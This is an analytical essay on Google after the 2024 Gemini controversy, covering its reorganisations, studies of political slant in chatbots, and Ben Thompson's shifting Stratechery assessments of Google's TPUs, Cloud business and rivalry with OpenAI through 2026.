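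Google's launch records could settle much of this. If nobody had tested the prompt "Viking" before the release, haste would be the best explanation. If testers had reported the results but no manager had the authority to delay the launch, Kantrowitz and Solana would be right about coordination. If ethics specialists had asked for historical and imaginary scenes to be treated differently and been overruled, that would support Mitchell. Thompson's political explanation needs more specific evidence, such as reviewers who saw the false pictures or one-sided answers and approved of them. No such evidence has come out.

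The evidence better supports a weaker version of Thompson's theory. Almost everyone Solana interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear" and said that employees were afraid to challenge the company's processes for almost any reason. This fear is a cultural problem in Schein's sense even if nobody had a political programme, because a process that people are afraid to question is likely to survive after it stops making sense. It is also close to Thompson's first diagnosis, timidity.

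### Was the slant peculiar to Google?

Other companies' chatbots leaned left too. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he reported that most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. This is a problem for explanations based on Google's history, because its search monopoly and "Don't be evil" motto can't explain why xAI's model had similar leanings.

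Rozado also tested five base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been tuned into chatbots. They did not show the same lean, but Rozado called this result inconclusive because their answers were so incoherent. If it held up, it would suggest that the slant comes from tuning, and so from companies' choices. In another experiment, he moved a model to the left or right by training it on a fairly small amount of politically slanted material. A company could therefore easily give its model a political lean on purpose, or do so by accident if the people who write and rate the example answers mostly agree with each other.

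These tests are limited because they make a model choose among fixed answers to political statements, which few users ask it to do. A model that scores as left-wing might still write equally good essays for both sides. The tests also don't cover images, where Gemini's failure was unusually conspicuous, although Meta's Imagine made similar mistakes. Rozado's results are therefore compatible with a cultural explanation, but that culture would have to be shared by much of the AI industry, so replacing Google's managers with people from its competitors might not have helped.

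### What Google changed

On 18 April 2024, less than two months after the pause, Pichai announced a reorganisation. He merged the teams that built AI models in Google Research and Google DeepMind, and moved the Responsible AI team from Research to DeepMind to work more closely with the people building the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024). 9to5Google reported that Google would also standardise its launch requirements for AI features and spend more on red-teaming. These changes addressed the complaints about testing and coordination more directly than they addressed Thompson's complaint about politics.

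The last section of Pichai's announcement, *Building for our AI future*, was headed "Mission First". In it, Pichai told employees that Google had a duty to be objective and trusted, and that it was a business, not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Google had just fired 28 employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. That was the more immediate cause of the message, though it also sounds like a response to Thompson.

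In October 2024, Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, the organisation under Hassabis that made the model. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave more efficient tuning of the models as one reason. Raghavan, whose division had released the faulty image feature, became chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over the division. Google did not present his move as a punishment. Josh Woodward now runs the Gemini app, which Sissie Hsiao led in 2024.

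Power over Gemini has since moved closer to Pichai. In June 2025 he made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well, reporting directly to him (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu took over, without the title of chief executive. According to 9to5Google, he is responsible for both the models and the Gemini app. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company. Pichai is still chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

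Employees' politics also seem to have less influence on what Google does. In 2018, after a staff revolt over a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). By 2026, activist employees were clearly losing on this issue at least, though Thompson had feared they were running Google.

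The complaints about leadership have lasted longer. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google neglected coding because it was too preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and they described Hassabis as absent. Google disputed that he was absent but accepted that it needed to improve at coding. These complaints resemble the ones Solana heard about priorities and direction in 2024, but they don't involve diversity politics.

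### Measurements of political slant since 2024

Two studies from 2025 suggest that Gemini became one of the more balanced chatbots. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, two of them at Stanford, asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models, and even Democrats tended to see it. Google's models were rated the least slanted overall, and the perceived slant of OpenAI's was four times as large.

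Perceived slant is useful because it reflects how users experience the answers, but a model can look neutral by being vague. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as less slanted. A chatbot that won't say whether Hitler did more harm than Elon Musk might score well if it were equally evasive on less absurd questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test that is closer to the complaints of February 2024. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. A model counted as even-handed if it helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored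 66%. One of Anthropic's models did the grading, so gaps of a point or two among the leaders mean little. But Anthropic competes with Google and had no reason to favor Gemini, and a model that would argue for one theory of rights and refuse to argue for the other, as Gemini did in 2024, should do badly on this test.

Neither study measured the Gemini of February 2024, so neither shows how much Gemini has improved since then. Both dealt with text, and Google has since replaced the models they tested. Still, a company controlled by employees determined to tell users what to believe would be unlikely to come first in both studies.

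Google recovered without announcing a purge, and under Sundar Pichai, the chief executive Thompson had wanted it to consider removing. This is good evidence that a purge was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that culture had nothing to do with the failure, because Pichai also reorganised the teams responsible and told employees to leave politics out of their work. Thompson had cited Schein's view that changing a culture is a leader's job, and Pichai may have changed some of Google's culture himself.

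## Why did Thompson come to put more weight on Google's strengths?

Six weeks after calling for changes at the top of Google, Thompson published a much warmer article about the company. He already thought highly of its assets. In December 2023 he had considered Google better equipped than anyone to build a universal assistant, and he later praised its research and infrastructure in the same article in which he attacked its culture. From April 2024 he gave those assets more weight because he saw a way for Google to profit from them without putting its search ads at risk.

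### Culture and nature

Stratechery's *Gemini 1.5 and Google's Nature* (April 2024) was about a conference held by Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and software to other organisations. Thompson called the opening presentation by far Google's most impressive of the AI era, partly because the company knew exactly what its advantages were. Both Pichai and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, began their remarks with infrastructure.

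Thompson argued that a company can change its business model and its culture but not its nature. IBM changed both under Lou Gerstner in the 1990s, but it was still a broad company by nature, so Gerstner was right to keep it in one piece and sell internet services to large businesses. Microsoft's nature was to integrate its products around Windows. When Windows was no longer central, it did much the same around Teams, its workplace chat program. Google's nature, in Thompson's account, is its reliance on scale and "an overwhelming infrastructure advantage".

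Thompson had written in February about what Google needed to change, and was now describing what it could build on. He did not withdraw his complaint about its culture. He wrote that the new products needed a different business model from advertising, and that Google would have to learn to support its customers "instead of tolerating them".

A company's nature is a looser idea than Christensen's disruption. Thompson identified the natures of IBM and Microsoft once their recoveries were under way, when it was easier to see which traits had lasted. A company's nature can also be a handicap. In *An Interview with Google Cloud Platform CEO Thomas Kurian* (April 2025), Thompson told Kurian that a former Google employee, who now runs the networking company Tailscale, had said it was very hard to start anything at Google because the company builds everything for massive scale. Kurian answered that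 well over 60% of AI startups ran on Google Cloud.

### How Google's chips help with long documents

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). They specialise in the arithmetic that neural networks need and are less flexible than the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to most of the industry. Thompson cared more about how Google had designed TPUs to work together, within a cluster and even across data centres, than about any single chip.

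His main evidence was Gemini 1.5's context window, the amount of material the model could process at once, which was a million tokens (pieces of words). In one demonstration, Gemini compared a supplier's 80-page proposal with a rulebook of over 100 pages and found that the supplier had not listed its security certifications. In another, it changed a website after reading more than 100,000 lines of code. Thompson found the coding demonstration implausible and thought one about marketing was weak. Still, he saw an advantage over the usual method, in which a program searches a company's files and gives the model only the passages that look relevant. Competitors could build that kind of search too, and it takes some work to set up, whereas with a long context window a user just uploads the files.

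Long windows are expensive because a standard transformer compares every token with every other token. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens at the time. A million tokens is about 8 times as much text, but it requires about 61 times as many comparisons, since the number of pairs rises from roughly 16 billion to 1 trillion. (The rest of the model's work grows only in line with the text, so the total cost rises by less than 61 times.)

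Thompson wrote that memory requirements also grow quadratically, and that Google had clearly overcome the problem. Google had not explained how, but he guessed that it used something like Ring Attention, a method that divides a long text among many chips.

He was right about the comparisons but only partly right about memory. A program needs that much memory only if it stores all the comparisons at once. If it works through them in blocks, keeping running totals and discarding the rest, memory use grows only in proportion to the text's length. FlashAttention, a method published in 2022, does this on a single chip. Ring Attention does it across many chips, each passing its data to the next until every part of the text has been compared with every other part.

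Neither method reduces the number of comparisons. If 8 chips hold 16,000 tokens each, they hold 128,000 in total, and a million tokens would need about 63 chips. Each chip would still hold 16,000 tokens, but it would have to compare them with a million tokens instead of 128,000, which is nearly eight times the work.

Thompson's conclusion mostly holds despite this correction, because a company with a huge number of well-connected chips can process long documents faster. But the correction means that Google's advantage is in cost and speed, which a competitor with enough money can match. OpenAI, which relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, offered a million-token context window with GPT-4.1 about a year later.

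### A business that AI does not disrupt

In a June 2025 Stratechery review of the largest technology companies, Thompson weighed these strengths against his older worries. He rated Google's infrastructure and data "Best" and its models "Good", but still listed chatbots as disruptive to its core business. The previous two years had gone better for Google than he expected, but he wrote that its fundamental position had hardly changed.

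Thompson thought data might be Google's most important advantage. Its video generator, Veo, could learn from YouTube, and its language models benefited because no website can realistically block the crawler Google uses to index the web. Google had also spent years scanning books and archiving research papers.

But he thought that relying on TPUs, while it saved money on chips, could also hold Google back. It meant competing with everything built around Nvidia's chips, which could leave Google with worse tools and slower access to other people's innovations. He also suspected that Google had tuned Gemini too closely to benchmarks, because its usage, compared with that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, seemed much lower than its scores would suggest. On phones, he asked whether Google could "actually make a good product".

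Thompson found Google Cloud "much more promising". Google can rent TPUs and sell Gemini to businesses without undermining search, because those customers are not skipping ads. In the interview with Kurian, Thompson called Cloud complementary to Google's consumer business, not disruptive. Cloud also offered an answer to his complaint about Google's culture. Selling to large organisations takes partnerships and a willingness to work with customers' existing systems, and Thompson thought Kurian had made impressive progress in teaching Google to do this since taking over the division.

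### Gemini 3 and the sale of TPUs

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which was trained on TPUs and beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. In Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* (December 2025), Thompson compared the previous two weeks to *The Empire Strikes Back*, with Google as the empire. He attributed Gemini 3's success mainly to its size and the amount of computing that went into it, and said that OpenAI had struggled to build models much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI had made up for this with models that reason at length before answering, which gives better results in many cases but takes time and money.

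Thompson at first counted Nvidia among the winners. He reasoned that although Gemini 3 proved a company could compete without paying Nvidia's prices, Google's competitors now had to catch up quickly. Google had been working on TPUs for a decade, so those competitors were better off buying more Nvidia chips than waiting for their own.

He now wrote that he had missed an important point, that Google could sell TPUs to those competitors. Google had already made a deal with Anthropic, and there were rumours of another with Meta. Smaller cloud companies, many of them former cryptocurrency miners with access to electricity, were a third group of customers.

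Thompson thought Nvidia had once had three advantages over TPUs: faster chips, more flexible chips, and CUDA, the software that most AI engineers know how to use. He thought flexibility would still matter if TPUs became as fast. He was less sure about CUDA, because Nvidia sells to a fairly small number of very large customers, and a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to rewrite its software. Large cloud companies had done this before, when they adapted their systems to AMD's processors and weakened Intel's hold on data centres. But he noted that TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, and its capacity might limit both companies.

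### Why he still believed in ChatGPT

Thompson then asked whether Google was a bigger threat to Nvidia or to OpenAI. He liked OpenAI's chances better, even though it was losing more money than ever and had agreed to buy computing power with revenue it did not yet have.

Thompson argued that a business's moat, its protection from competitors, depends more on how many separate customers it has than on the usual measure, how hard it is for each customer to switch. The chief executive of a cloud company can order engineers to stop using Nvidia's CUDA software, and a few such decisions could hurt Nvidia badly. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Google would have to win them over one at a time. Thompson saw the same strength in Google's search engine, which people keep using even though they could leave with one click.

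This fits Google's long dominance of search, but it assumes that a competitor has to persuade each person to form a new habit. Google can also change a product people already use, as it did when it put AI Mode inside Search. Most people who use AI Mode presumably never decided to leave ChatGPT. People can also use both for different questions, and then the number of users is a poor guide to which company gets the valuable questions.

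Thompson's own doubts about OpenAI were mostly about advertising. He argued that ads would pay for free users, bring in more of them and teach OpenAI what they wanted to buy. Google had started to earn money from search less than two years after launching it, but ChatGPT was three years old and still had no ads, which he called "a dereliction of business duty". Google, meanwhile, could use its search profits to try to outlast OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, which answered his complaint, but the company was still far behind Google in advertising.

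Thompson ends the article by questioning his long-held theory that controlling demand "trumps everything else". Google had been his best example, but now it might disprove the theory by using its money, data and chips to beat a younger company with a huge and loyal audience. He said he was nervous and excited to find out whether it would.

### Money as the scarce resource

Thompson went further six months later, after Alphabet announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares and similar securities, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built. His article *The Google Capital Company* (2 June 2026) compares Google's two main businesses to two of Berkshire's. See's Candies needs very little investment, but it can't usefully reinvest most of its profit. The BNSF railway needs billions of dollars of investment a year, but it earned $5.5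 billion in 2025, probably more than See's has made in over fifty years. Berkshire used the profits from businesses like See's to buy businesses like BNSF.

Google's search advertising would be the sweet shop and Cloud the railway. Cloud lost $1.2 billion on revenue of $2.6 billion in the last quarter of 2019, but made $6.6 billion on revenue of $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its 33% margin was well below the 45% at Google Services, but Thompson thought AI might give Cloud far more room to grow than advertising, because advertising can only be a fraction of the economy.

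Thompson saw two possible explanations for the share sale. Google had $126 billion in cash and about $81 billion of debt, so it could easily have borrowed more. It may have planned to borrow as well, because demand for computing was even greater than people thought. Or it may have been unsure that its investment would pay off and wanted new shareholders to take on some of the risk. Thompson wrote that the second explanation might be right if Google did not follow the share sale with a large sale of debt.

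Earlier in 2026, Thompson had argued that the company with the best product would attract the most users, and with them the money to buy whatever computing it needed. That argument depends on there being enough computing to buy. He now suggested that if it ran short, the company able to raise the most cash would get the most capacity, and could use or sell it to make more cash. TPUs would also give Google a lasting cost advantage. This was a bigger change than anything he had written about Gemini, because it allowed that controlling demand might no longer decide who wins.

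An update the following week covered Google's purchase of computing power from SpaceX. Google had the best infrastructure, but it still did not have enough of its own. Thompson called the deal seemingly bullish for Nvidia in *AI*, Stratechery's public index of its writing on the subject. Non-subscribers can read only a one-line summary of each of the 2026 updates discussed here and below, so Thompson's conclusions are public but most of his reasoning is not.

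### Cloud's results and the Anthropic question

Google Cloud has since grown faster than the June figures implied. Its revenue rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, Xinhua reported. Cloud's revenue is now 32% of Google Services' revenue, up from 22% two quarters earlier. Its margin widened to 36.2%, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

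Building this infrastructure is also expensive. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and that the company expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in the June share sale, which would cover less than half of this year's capital spending. For now, Google's cash advantage therefore depends on investors' willingness to supply more. Luke Lango, an analyst Gerut quotes, called this a problem of how to pay for the buildout, not a sign of a lack of demand.

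Google now has a real business selling TPUs, the possibility Thompson had missed in November 2025. Alphabet called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth, Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Kurian said customers were buying much more than a chip, because a system also includes storage, networking and software.

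It is less clear how many customers account for this growth. In May, Thompson wrote that Wall Street loved Google's earnings because the company was already making money from its investments, then added in brackets that "it might be all Anthropic". In August, he wrote that the next results "seemed to confirm the Anthropic hedge". He presumably meant that Google gains even if Claude beats Gemini, since it owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Anthropic arranged roughly $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, according to Epoch AI's *will financing bottleneck ai compute*, and the chip company Broadcom has conditionally backed much of it in case Anthropic stops paying.

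If Anthropic is behind much of the growth, Cloud's results are good evidence for Thompson's view of Google's infrastructure but poor evidence that people prefer Google's AI. The results would also depend on how well one customer does. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, Thompson judged its core business very profitable but warned that competition might wipe out all of the profits.

### Gemini's users and Google's direction

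Gemini has become more competitive. An early version of Gemini 4, called Carbon, topped one index of AI models in late October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The lead was brief, and in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Google's next release third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

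Thompson's doubt about real-world use has weakened too. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, and Rijo reports that traffic from developers who build on Google's models rose by 40% in three months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only about one weekly count in four. Gemini's weekly audience must therefore be smaller than a billion, and OpenAI's lead is wider than the difference between the two totals.

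Thompson's remaining worry in 2026 was whether Google's parts were working toward the same goals. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, he asked whether DeepMind was "aligned with Google's business objectives". In *the data center veto*, a weekly digest by Thompson and his podcast co-host Andrew Sharp, Sharp writes that Thompson had highlighted a DeepMind approach to building human-level AI that was distinct from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Sharp also thought Google was throwing ten kinds of "AI spaghetti" at the wall to see what stuck. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind less than three months later.

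In September Thompson wrote about agents, AI programs that shop, book and send messages on a person's behalf. Meta had launched one called Muse, and he asked "where is Google?" A few days later he called agents the ultimate Aggregators and said providing them was the biggest prize in technology. Google now plans to bring agents to Search and make money from them later, according to Rijo.

On 2 November, after slower growth in search revenue sent Alphabet's shares down, Thompson wrote that the disappointing results looked a lot like Facebook's, "and that's a credit to Google". He was probably thinking of times when Facebook moved its users to new formats, such as short videos, that at first earned less than its news feed. He had accused Google of "abject timidity" in February 2024, but now he thought it was being more aggressive than people gave it credit for.
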